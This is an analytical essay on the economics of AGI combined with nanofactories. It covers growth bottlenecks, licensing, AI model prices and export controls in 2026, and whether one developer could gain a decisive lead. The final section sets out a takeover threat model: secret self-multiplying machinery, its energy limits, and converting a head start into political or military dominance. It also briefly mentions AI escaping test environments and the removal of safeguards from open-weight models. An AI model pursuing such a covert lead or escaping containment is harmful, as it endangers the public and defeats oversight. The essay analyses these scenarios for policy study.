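The columns in which resources move are too optimistic, because many accountants would make poor electricians and a chip plant can't be turned into a hospital. No one knows whether σ would stay the same through such large changes, either. Still, the table shows that a weak link can allow an enormous increase in output before it eventually stops growth. If only a third of the economy becomes free, the physical two-thirds severely limit output, but if only 1% still needs people, the limit might be hundreds of times today's output.

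*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last 1% will be human checking of the AI's work. If so, the limit would not be physical, and neither robots nor nanofactories would remove it, though people freed from the other 99% could spend much more time checking.

### How easily thinking replaces physical work

These calculations depend on σ, which nobody can measure for an AI that does not yet exist. Jones and Tonetti infer a low value from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, and from trends in spending on computers. Computing became much cheaper and more plentiful after 2000, but its share of American business income fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If σ were above one, the share should have risen.

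In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Kording and the economist Marinescu give a more physical reason for the same view. Things like arms and excavator shovels change the world, and intelligence helps people use them well. A better controller lets a car factory produce more and waste less, but once the machines run as fast as they safely can, further intelligence adds nothing. Kording and Marinescu therefore expect the returns to AI to level off if the supply of machinery and physical labour stays fixed.

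Their evidence is mixed. They cite findings that computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point a year to growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, which is relevant, though those machines couldn't do whole jobs. They also point out that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful, but that is weak evidence of what a million expert workers could do. Their assumption that machinery grows slowly is the most likely to be wrong. They note that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 in 30 years, while the price of AI has been halving about every six months. But an AGI that could design and operate better robots would change the trend in robot prices.

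Epoch AI believes thinking can replace physical work much more easily. About a third of American workers moved to remote work in early 2020, and GDP fell by only 9%, with part of that fall due to millions of people stopping work altogether. Fitting a model to the period gives a σ of about 13, though Epoch AI warns against taking that figure literally. If σ is 10 and AI increases the number of remote workers at least 100-fold, the economy in the model grows more than tenfold. If that took ten years, growth would average about 26% a year.

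The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high figure, because the many people who could do their existing jobs from home still relied on supermarkets, power stations and delivery drivers. Their experience does not show that more remote work could replace physical work. The easiest replacements also come first, so a σ estimated from a small shift would probably be too high for a very large one. Epoch AI's pessimistic value of 0.5, which it takes from studies of how well other goods can replace food, seems a safer assumption for software-only AGI.

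### Explosive growth or a slow acceleration

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate, lasting a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance at about 65%, assuming AI can do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10–20%.

Clancy uses an example to explain why growth was steady in the past. Suppose inventors have to complete many tasks, and machines take over 1% of them every year. If the inventors who did those tasks retrain for the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1% more people. If new ideas also become 1% harder to find, the two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2% despite continual automation. To break this pattern, machines would have to take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

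Besiroglu expects AI to do that. Past inventions each automated a small piece of work, and firms had to reorganise around each one, but a system that could do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once. Hanson describes the same possibility by comparing automation to a rising sea. For two centuries machines have taken over human tasks gradually, like water creeping up a slope. If the cheapest intelligent machines had roughly human abilities in all areas, the water would reach a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood most of the remaining tasks.

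The results of the 2025 and 2026 models depend mostly on whether any tasks remain that AI can't do. Pascual Restrepo (2025) of Yale, writing for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. The economy then automates every task that could limit its growth, output grows in step with computing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People may keep some jobs, but only ones that growth doesn't depend on.

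*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to this model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking or handling objects is often harder for machines than chess, which is difficult for people. If computing power has a ceiling, people can keep essential physical jobs because automating them is too expensive. If computing power is unlimited, people keep such jobs permanently only if at least one is impossible to automate. This makes it hard to argue that the physical economy will limit AGI forever, because human bodies already show that physical machinery can do all of these jobs. It is much easier to argue that the limit will last for decades.

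Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how long this limit might last. They calibrate one version of their model to the American private business sector since 1950. Growth still accelerates, because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but it reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March 2026 draft, growth in this version approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% by 2040 for the fast version and argues that even this is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, with automation happening sooner.

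The slow version is uncertain despite its precise figures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period. Those estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had gone half as fast, that lower bound would fall to 0.1 points. The slow version is also just short of the point at which the model's growth explodes, and its growth rate approaches 19% a year, though only in the very distant future.

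Other recent models reach either result. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) compare three paths for the United States without assigning them probabilities.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
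| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, even though σ is only 0.5 and robots don't improve rapidly. Weak links therefore don't rule out very fast growth for a few years. AI's contribution to research adds well under 1% to labour productivity in all three cases, because physical tasks still slow research. Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably too low.

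The extreme scenario also shows how a physical bottleneck could create an incentive to remove it. By 2030, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. Rising pay for electricians and builders makes it more profitable to develop robots that can do their work. Trammell and Korinek argue that this incentive would eventually lead to full automation even if robots never became cheaper, as long as they could be built at some price. Clancy replies that rising wages have encouraged automation for more than a century without speeding up growth.

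GDP may also be the wrong measure of what Hall and Drexler had in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes growth in buildings, machines and manufactured goods from growth in GDP. When goods become very cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever remains scarce. Physical production could therefore grow enough to rebuild a country's cities in a few years while GDP grew much less.

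### Investment and adoption so far

Spending on computers is still a small part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information-processing equipment in 2024 at about $0.5 trillion, or less than 2% of GDP. They conclude that if AI automated research, companies could greatly expand research before a shortage of people to build the chips held them back.

Spending more on chips and power increases their supply only after a delay. AI developers are still short of chips, and new power plants and transmission lines take years to build. This fits the weak-links account, in which cheaper and better software raises the value of whatever remains scarce. Besiroglu expects investors to put money into removing such bottlenecks, because doing so becomes more profitable as everything else gets cheaper.

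Most businesses had changed little by 2025. Kording and Marinescu cite a report from that year in which 40% of firms had introduced general-purpose language models, but only 5% had succeeded with custom-built AI tools. In a survey of American adults in the second half of 2024, users said AI saved them 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% when averaged across everyone surveyed. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported that one in five American workers say AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

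These figures show that companies adopt today's AI gradually and that many have struggled to fit it into their work. They can't show how fast AGI would spread, because a firm that could hire an AI for a whole job might have to reorganise very little.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States, and that the gap could reach two points by 2028. Korinek and colleagues report that AI has so far had only muted effects on the labour market, though its use has grown rapidly. In their model, almost all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with either.

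Computing's share of income may be more informative over the next few years. It rose during the internet boom of the late 1990s and then fell for two decades. Jones and Tonetti use this as part of their case for a low σ. If AI keeps raising computing's share even as computing gets cheaper, their estimate is probably too low, and software could do more without new factories than they expect. A rise that lasts only while chips are scarce would not be evidence against their estimate.

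## Whether licences limit software more than they limit factories

Nanofactories could end a shortage of machinery but would not end licensing. Some people expect fees and government restrictions to hold back software-only AGI. This is a reason to add nanofactories only if the same fees and restrictions would hold them back less.

### Hanson's five scenarios

In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson works out how nanotechnology would change the cost of making things. He starts with a cautious assumption, and each later scenario adds another to those before it. He leaves the debate over feasibility to engineers, though he thinks the milder scenarios are more likely.

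The mildest form of molecular manufacturing is atomic precision, in which manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. They might sell cheaper and smaller computers and sensors, or tiny medical implants. Each product would still come from a specialised factory, so licensing would probably work much as it does now.

General plants come next. These are factories that can each make many kinds of product, and they displace most specialised factories. Hanson compares them with computers, which displaced most special-purpose signal processors even though those chips were faster and used less energy. They did so because mass production made computers cheap, and because writing a program is usually easier than designing a new device. If general plants had the same advantages, firms could offer more variety and change their products faster, since a new design would not need a new factory.

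In the local production scenario, small general-purpose plants in or near people's homes do most manufacturing, with almost no human help. Producers spend little on transport and labour, but still pay for energy, materials, waste disposal, rent for the plant, design, marketing and regulation. Hobbyists could design products, as they write programs for personal computers, and people could share stolen designs. Hanson expects any company that owned the technical standards for these machines to hold "a commanding position in the economy", as Intel and Microsoft did with personal computers.

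He also describes how sellers might bundle designs as cable television companies bundle channels, since an extra channel costs those companies little and different customers value different ones. A household would spend most of its income on one "lifestyle package" and could then make any of the clothes, furniture, food and cars in it, paying extra only for materials and energy. The sellers would have to cooperate closely and stop customers from sharing designs across packages.

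Over-capacity is the scenario that matters most for licences. In this scenario, local plants become so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle, as home computers do. The machinery then adds almost nothing to a product's price, and the fixed costs of design, marketing and regulation usually make up most of it, as they do for software and music.

A plant can copy itself in much less than a year only in the last scenario, self-reproduction. Hanson treats this as one possible, perhaps quick, route to over-capacity. The first group to achieve it would also gain a sudden cost advantage, including a military one. But self-copying factories would not make design, marketing or regulation cheaper. So the closer nanofactories came to their supporters' hopes, the more the economy would depend on the kind of licence that people expect to hold back software.

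### A car that costs $200 to make

Freitas estimates that a home nanofactory could make goods for about $1 a kilogram, made up of 70 cents for raw materials, 10 cents for the machine and 20 cents for taxes, fees and similar costs. He thinks a car made of diamond-like material might weigh 200 kilograms, so it would cost about $200 to make. The table combines this with Friedman's example of a car that costs $100 million to design, to show roughly when design would make up most of the cost.

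| Cars sold | Design cost per car | Total cost per car | Design's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,200 | 98% |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 | 83% |
| 1 million | $100 | $300 | 33% |
| 10 million | $10 | $210 | 5% |

Hanson's conclusion therefore holds for products that sell in small or moderate numbers, but not for a standard car that millions of people want. Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit made a similar point in their 1991 popular book *Unbounding the Future*. They separate the costs of developing each kind of product, such as design, technology licences and regulatory approval, from the costs of making each copy. Development costs can become very low per copy if producers make enough copies. If they stay high, they argue, it will be because people keep choosing new products over old ones, which is hardly a reason to complain.

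The book's very optimistic prediction that products could become as cheap as potatoes is based on the costs of energy, materials, equipment and labour. It calls the costs of design, regulation and insurance, which matter most here, "beyond predicting" because they depend on what people want. It also criticises American law because it tends to block new risks, however small, while people go on suffering larger old ones.

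A large share of a small price may still be a small amount, though. A car that cost $1,200, including $1,000 for design, would be far cheaper than today's cars. Licences would reduce what people gained from nanofactories, but would not come close to cancelling it. The same is true of AGI, where even the worst cases in the earlier pricing example removed only one or two doublings.

### How the owners of designs would get paid

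Friedman says he worked out the economics of nanotechnology for a 1987 MIT talk. In the lecture that plusultratech transcribed, he starts with the fact that large fixed costs favour large firms. In the table above, a company that sells a million cars can charge $300 per car, undercutting one that sells 100,000 and needs to charge $1,200. That would normally lead to a monopoly, but people want different cars, so he expects several companies, each with some power to set prices because its cars suit particular customers.

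Copying threatens this arrangement, because rivals could learn a car's design by taking one apart. Friedman points out that British authors once earned good money in the United States without copyright there. The authorised publisher got the manuscript early and made most of its sales before a pirate could set the type. If a pirate edition appeared, the publisher issued a cheap "fighting edition" so that the pirate never recovered its costs. Nanofactories would remove most of that head start, since a rival could begin production within hours.

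Friedman suggests several ways to pay designers anyway:

- The law might work better than it does for music, because a car is harder to hide than a file.
- The car could check its owner's DNA and refuse to start for anyone else.
- It could play advertisements through hardware spread so finely through its structure that nobody could remove it.
- A patron could pay for the design in return for credit, as Renaissance nobles paid poets.
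- Volunteers could design it for the reputation, as they do with open-source software.

He calls the result a software economy with very "hard" software.

Freitas expects companies to restrict the factories themselves. In his example, a nanofactory costs $10 to make and sells for $4,400. The manufacturer could not keep that price if customers could use one nanofactory to make another, so he assumes the manufacturer would prevent this. Agricultural companies face a similar problem because seeds also copy themselves, and they survive partly by selling farmers new seed every season. Alternatively, a company might give the nanofactories away and charge a subscription for the designs, like a phone company that gives away handsets.

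A nanofactory that its owner can't copy lacks the property that was supposed to make it transformative. The manufacturer could still use self-copying machines to expand its own plants as fast as it liked. An AI company is in the same position today, since it can run as many copies of its model as it has chips for, while its customers only rent access.

### Free designs from AGI

AGI could weaken design owners' power by designing products cheaply. If it cut the cost of designing the car from $100 million to $1 million, design would add only $100 to each car in a run of 10,000. Even an expensive AGI could do this, because it would design the car only once. A licence fee therefore matters less when people use AGI to design products than when they need it to work for them every day.

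Current models can already do simple design. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists hardware components among the things that model designs. Inc. Russia reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, turns a description, sketch or picture into a 3D design that people can edit and send to a 3D printer. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which would let anyone with enough computing power run it. These designs are shapes to be printed in plastic, whereas a nanofactory product might have billions of moving parts.

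Even if designs were free, several costs would also remain. A carmaker would still have to crash-test its cars, and somebody would have to accept liability if they were unsafe. Regulators may want evidence that no simulation can supply. An AGI's new design could still infringe a patent on a mechanism it uses. And if anyone could produce a thousand car designs in an afternoon, buyers would find it harder to tell which were good, a cost that Hanson counts as marketing.

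The owner of the factory standard would be the hardest to bypass. If nanofactories accepted only designs that their manufacturer had approved, the manufacturer could charge for approval however cheap the designs were. An AGI might design an unrestricted nanofactory, but someone would have to build the first one without using the restricted machines. Free designs would therefore weaken the owners of individual products more than whoever controls the machines.

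### What AI costs in late 2026

The AI market shows how well software owners can keep their prices up. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than an average English word. The table gives list prices for some leading models. The American prices come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the Chinese prices from Outlook Business' *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*.

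| Model | Developer | Open weights? | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | No | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | No | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | No | $4 | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Yes | $3 | $15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | No | $2 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | DeepSeek | Yes | $0.15 | $0.60 |

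Fable 5.2 costs more than 50 times as much as DeepSeek's small model, but it can do much harder work. Open weights don't guarantee a low price, because somebody still has to pay for the chips that run the model. Even with its open weights, Kimi K3 costs more than GPT-6.2 Sol.

LLM prices have fallen very quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes between June and October. OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 for input and $6 for output, cut both prices by 80% at the end of July, and released a successor in September at $0.10 and $0.50. It also launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 and $50, then on 29 September released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found about as good as Astra, at a fifth of the price.

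The price of cache reads, in which a model re-reads earlier text, also fell. A coding agent re-reads its whole conversation at every step, and Woolf puts cache reads at 96–99% of its token costs. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Across the customers of Vercel, a company that passes requests to many AI models, the average cost per token in October was 43% of its April level, but total spending still rose.

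Lower licence fees don't account for all of the price cuts. Anthropic said that one of its cheaper models, Opus 5.5, also took less computing to run. But Woolf thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly answering each other's price cuts, and that an 80% cut needs some outside pressure to explain it. Without that cut, Luna would have cost more than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro for the same quality in OpenAI's own comparison.

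### The pressure from open-weight models

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On general ability, the best have been about four months behind since January 2026, a gap Epoch AI compares with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

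If these lags persist, the owner of a uniquely capable AGI could charge a monopoly price for perhaps half a year. Friedman expected software monopolies to be short, but probably not that short. The lags cover only released models, though, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

Many customers have switched. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* describes companies that send routine work to cheap models and save expensive ones for hard problems, which can cut the cost of some work by up to 95%. Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to its own models and the Chinese GLM models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) cites a report that Chinese models' share of companies' token use on the platform OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. This figure overstates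 their share of the whole market, because people use OpenRouter largely for open-weight models.

Market share may not be the best measure. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the price without winning the market, because their existence limits what everyone else can charge.

Moonshot's experience in July also fits the earlier conclusion that chips limit AI more than fees do. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity. It planned to publish the weights a week later, which would give up some control over the software but let other companies run the model on their own hardware.

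### Terms that restrict use

Developers of open models have begun to ask for money too. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3's licence lets companies use the model internally for free. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if its total revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue might therefore need an agreement before its first sale of access to Kimi. Alibaba put similar terms on its largest model and left a smaller one free. DeepSeek kept its permissive licence but raised the price of its own service at busy times.

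Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30% of what companies like Microsoft earn from hosting its models. To pass on the full 30% share, a host would have to charge its customers 1.43 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7). Even if the higher price led customers to halve their use, one doubling would make up the loss, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles in about nine months.

Free weights could become scarcer. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released in November, is closed. @IT also reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said in 2025 that open-weight models cost a lot to develop and that their developers often lack a clear way to pay for the work. The Chinese state supports several of these developers, and Nvidia gives models away to sell chips. If that support ended, the four-month lag could grow, and closed developers could charge more.

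Closed models come with limits on what customers may do. Anthropic automatically sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models, and keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Organisations that pass its checks can use a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.2, at the same price. OpenAI likewise sells its cybersecurity and life-science models only through trusted-access programmes. For a group that wanted AGI to design proteins for the first molecular machines, safety rules might cause more delay than the price. Someone who ran an open-weight model could avoid such rules, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can also remove its built-in safeguards.

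### Government licences

A state can stop the sale of a model altogether. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company cut off access to the models for all users. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the government that people could get around the models' safeguards.

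Two weeks later the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing future models.

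The interruption lasted 19 days, about 5% of a year, so a monopoly price that halved the number of users would have done more damage over that year. But no customer could pay to get around the order, and the government could have kept it in force much longer. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

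An executive order from the same month set up a voluntary framework for developers to show new models to the government before release. Lawyers disagree about how voluntary it is. Just Security points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licence, and argues that courts would quickly block one without a basis in statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, and says the administration reportedly finished it in August without publishing it. The treatment of Anthropic supports the Center's view, because it showed developers that the government could use existing export-control law against a model it didn't like.

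Governments can also restrict software through the hardware it needs. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips, according to Inc. Russia. Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, so chip controls that slow them down could let American companies charge higher fees.

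China has proposed its own export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the October draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Open-source projects would get easier treatment, such as automatic licences. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps without a licence, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), because the draft applies to transfers of the technology, not to services. Companies already have to register such transfers, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October.

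### Would states control self-copying factories more tightly?

Governments would probably try to license nanofactories, because a nanofactory could make weapons as well as shoes, and governments already treat physical things that copy themselves more strictly than most software. For example, National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that under China's October proposals, a Chinese company could not sell a foreign buyer its reusable platform for developing certain gene and cell therapies, but could license the platform out or transfer the technology for a particular drug. The proposals make no such exception for specified methods of genetically modifying pathogens.

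A government would find it hard to control a self-copying factory while leaving its products unregulated, because one of those products is another factory. To allow the other products, it would have to ban the copies. Freitas expects such a ban and thinks manufacturers would support it because it would protect their sales.

He would set stricter limits on machines that could make their fuel from air. He warns that if someone connected a nanofactory to equipment that made its fuel from carbon dioxide and water, others might shrink the combination into a microscopic replicator that fed on air and spread freely. He thinks states might treat unauthorised builders as terrorists and allow such systems only in guarded facilities, with cameras and an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites.

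The technologies that China proposes to ban from export include AI that is good at replicating itself, writing malicious code and escaping from secure test environments, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the same set of announcements restricted drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers, so an economy of robot factories would need some government licences too.

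Nanofactories would be easier to inspect than software because they need a steady supply of feedstock and power, and they give off heat. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that it isn't clear what counts as exporting an AI model, which, unlike an ingot of metal, has no physical form. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy.

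However, a smuggled nanofactory might be even harder to contain than a leaked model. A state can restrict the chips a stolen AI needs, but a stolen nanofactory that could copy itself would need only simple chemicals and energy to make all the machinery its new owner wanted. This gives governments a strong reason to act before the first nanofactory leaves its laboratory.

There would also be some pressure against banning nanofactories. In July, when the White House hinted at stopping American companies from using Chinese models, a letter against banning open weights gathered 235 corporate signatures within about a week. A factory that made goods for $1 a kilogram would have many more supporters, and a country that banned it would become poorer relative to its rivals. States might well license nanofactories that cannot copy themselves and allow self-copying only at a few approved sites.

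If every new generation of factories had to wait for official approval before building the next, growth would slow proportionally more for nanofactories than for slower machines. The table adds that wait to the 10,000 seconds that Drexler's production systems would take to double, and to the year that robot factories might take.

| Wait for approval | Nanofactories double in | Robot factories double in | Nanofactories' advantage |
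|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 hours | 1 year | about 3,200 times |
| 30 days | 30 days | 13 months | 13 times |
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 2 times |

With a 30-day wait for each doubling, nanofactories would take two and a half years to double 30 times, instead of three and a half days. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but a one-year wait for each doubling would remove most of the reason to prefer nanofactories to ordinary robots.

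How much a licence slowed nanofactories would depend on whether the state approved designs or individual machines. The American framework reviews each new AI model once, and the developer can then run as many copies as it has chips for. If governments approved nanofactory designs in the same way, they would delay growth only once, at the start. If inspectors had to approve every new machine, the rate of approvals would limit growth, however fast the machines could copy themselves.

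## Whether the combination would give one developer a sudden lead

A developer with both AGI and nanofactories might be able to produce more than everyone else combined if it could multiply its machinery in private for a few weeks. But if it needed suppliers and customers at every step, other people would share in the gains. A government can license the first self-copying factory only if it finds out before the owner has built many more.

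Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They mainly debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project would overtake the world, and they used nanotechnology as a simpler test case. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

### Yudkowsky on making everything in one place

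Yudkowsky's essay "Total Nano Domination" starts with a puzzle about computers. People use computers to design better computers, yet no company or country turned an early lead in computing into control of the world. (A reader of *Total nano domination* on the forum LessWrong objected that wartime computing had given the Allies a large military advantage.)

His explanation is that computer makers depend on suppliers. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse, built software tools to help it build better ones. But it still had to buy chips and electricity, which its tools did not improve. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% better speeds up total progress by only 0.5%.

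A nanofactory would need far fewer suppliers. It would build from atoms, which don't need machining, and it could power itself if it could make solar cells. Its owner could keep each improvement private and use it to make the next one. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because nobody could have built the factories that make its chips. But someone who received a nanofactory and a library of designs might succeed.

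He did not conclude that the first group to build a nanofactory would win. The group would also need weapons or some other means of control, and somebody would have to design them. The factories' ability to copy themselves would probably also develop gradually. A factory that made 99% of its own parts might still need an expensive chip from an outside supplier. If suppliers could deliver only 1,000 of those chips a month, the owner could add only 1,000 factories a month, however quickly the existing factories made everything else. Meanwhile, rival countries would have nuclear missiles and machines that were nearly as good.

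Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a gradual transition, mainly because he expected engineering to stay difficult even after manufacturing became easy. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* made cautious assumptions everywhere except about debugging, where it assumed that broken parts would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

AI could remove this obstacle. Yudkowsky imagined researchers copied into nanocomputers and running 10,000 times faster than people. A team that had these researchers one day before its rivals would gain 27 years of research, and could build the results at once. He called the whole scenario unrealistic, partly because he expected someone to build a dangerous AI on such computers first. But he thought that races become less stable as each competitor takes over more of its own supply chain and research.

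He also pointed out that the order of events matters. If artificial researchers arrive while computers are still slow, the first ones give their owner no special advantage. The world now looks closer to this case because AI is arriving well before nanofactories, the chips it runs on are scarce, and several companies have systems of similar ability.

### Hanson on why production stays spread out

Hanson replied the same day with extracts from "Dreams of Autarky", an essay he had written in 1999. Autarky means self-sufficiency, and he argued that futurists expect too much of it. They imagine space colonies that make everything they need, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. Small independent groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they remain far more capable.

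Hanson thought Drexler's factories showed the same bias. A single device would have to automate all of manufacturing, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors, and that would take much better AI than existed. Yudkowsky answered that automation would probably increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing, until a few system administrators replaced the assembly-line workers. Hanson agreed, but said that automated factories could still specialise and ship parts to one another.

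In "Whither Manufacturing?", posted five days later, Hanson explained why large plants often beat small ones. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area:

cost ∝ output^(2/3)

A plant with 1,000 times the output then costs only 100 times as much, so each unit costs a tenth as much to make. But small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the best size depends on the product. Hanson added that manufacturers often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, which makes their work hard for an outsider to reproduce.

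This is a good argument against a nanofactory in every home, but a weaker one against a sudden lead, because a developer could put everything it needed on one large site. "Dreams of Autarky" is a more serious challenge because it concerns whether any single group could know and make enough. AGI weakens that challenge, since Hanson's main technical objection was that self-sufficient factories would need advanced AI, which the developer has in this case. The AGI would still lack the practical knowledge inside other companies, and would have to buy it, steal it or work it out again.

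### What a sudden lead would require

A developer would need four things at the same time:

- **A head start longer than the copying time.** The developer must multiply its machinery several times before a rival can obtain or copy the first machine.
- **Ready product designs.** Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* compares a nanofactory without designs to a modern supercomputer delivered in 1946 with no software and only switches to program it. An AGI could prepare designs in advance, but could not fully debug them until it had a nanofactory to build them.
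- **Energy and feedstock.** Machines that double every day also double their consumption every day.
- **Secrecy.** Rivals and governments must not find out, or must fail to act, until the lead is too large to reverse.

### A six-month head start

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so six months is a generous head start by current standards. If two developers begin with equal amounts of machinery and grow at the same rate,

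leader's machinery ÷ rival's machinery = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage when the rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 182 | about 6 × 10⁵⁴ times |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 times |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.4 times |

The first row is physically impossible. One kilogram of machinery that doubled every day would outweigh the Earth in 83 days, so its growth would have to stop long before the six months were over. The next table shows when it would stop, using Freitas's estimate that making each kilogram takes about 100 megajoules. At one doubling a day, each kilogram of machinery would need about 1.2 kilowatts.

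| Limit | Machinery it would support | Day reached |
|---|---|---|
| One large power station (1 gigawatt) | 860 tonnes | 20 |
| 1,000 square kilometres of Binder's solar film (40 gigawatts) | 35,000 tonnes | 25 |
| All the energy the world now uses (20 terawatts) | 17 million tonnes | 34 |
| Binder's solar film on all the world's land (6,000 terawatts) | 5 billion tonnes | 42 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 170 billion tonnes | 47 |
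| All the carbon in the air, if the machines were pure carbon | 520 billion tonnes | 49 |

The figure for sunlight comes from *The industrial explosion* and the one for carbon from Freitas. With Hall's much lower estimate of the energy needed per kilogram, growth would reach each energy limit about five days later. Some designs also need scarcer elements. Freitas calculates that a shortage of sulphur could make the early designs take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves in the wild, though a developer could buy sulphur cheaply.

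Land is probably the most important practical limit, because other people own nearly all of it. A developer with 1,000 square kilometres would be using all the sunlight that falls on it in less than four weeks. After that it would have to buy energy, expand out to sea or into space, or take land by force. The remaining five months of its head start would add little to its machinery, though it could use the time to turn its physical lead into a political or military one. With daily doubling, even a one-week head start would multiply a developer's machinery by 128.

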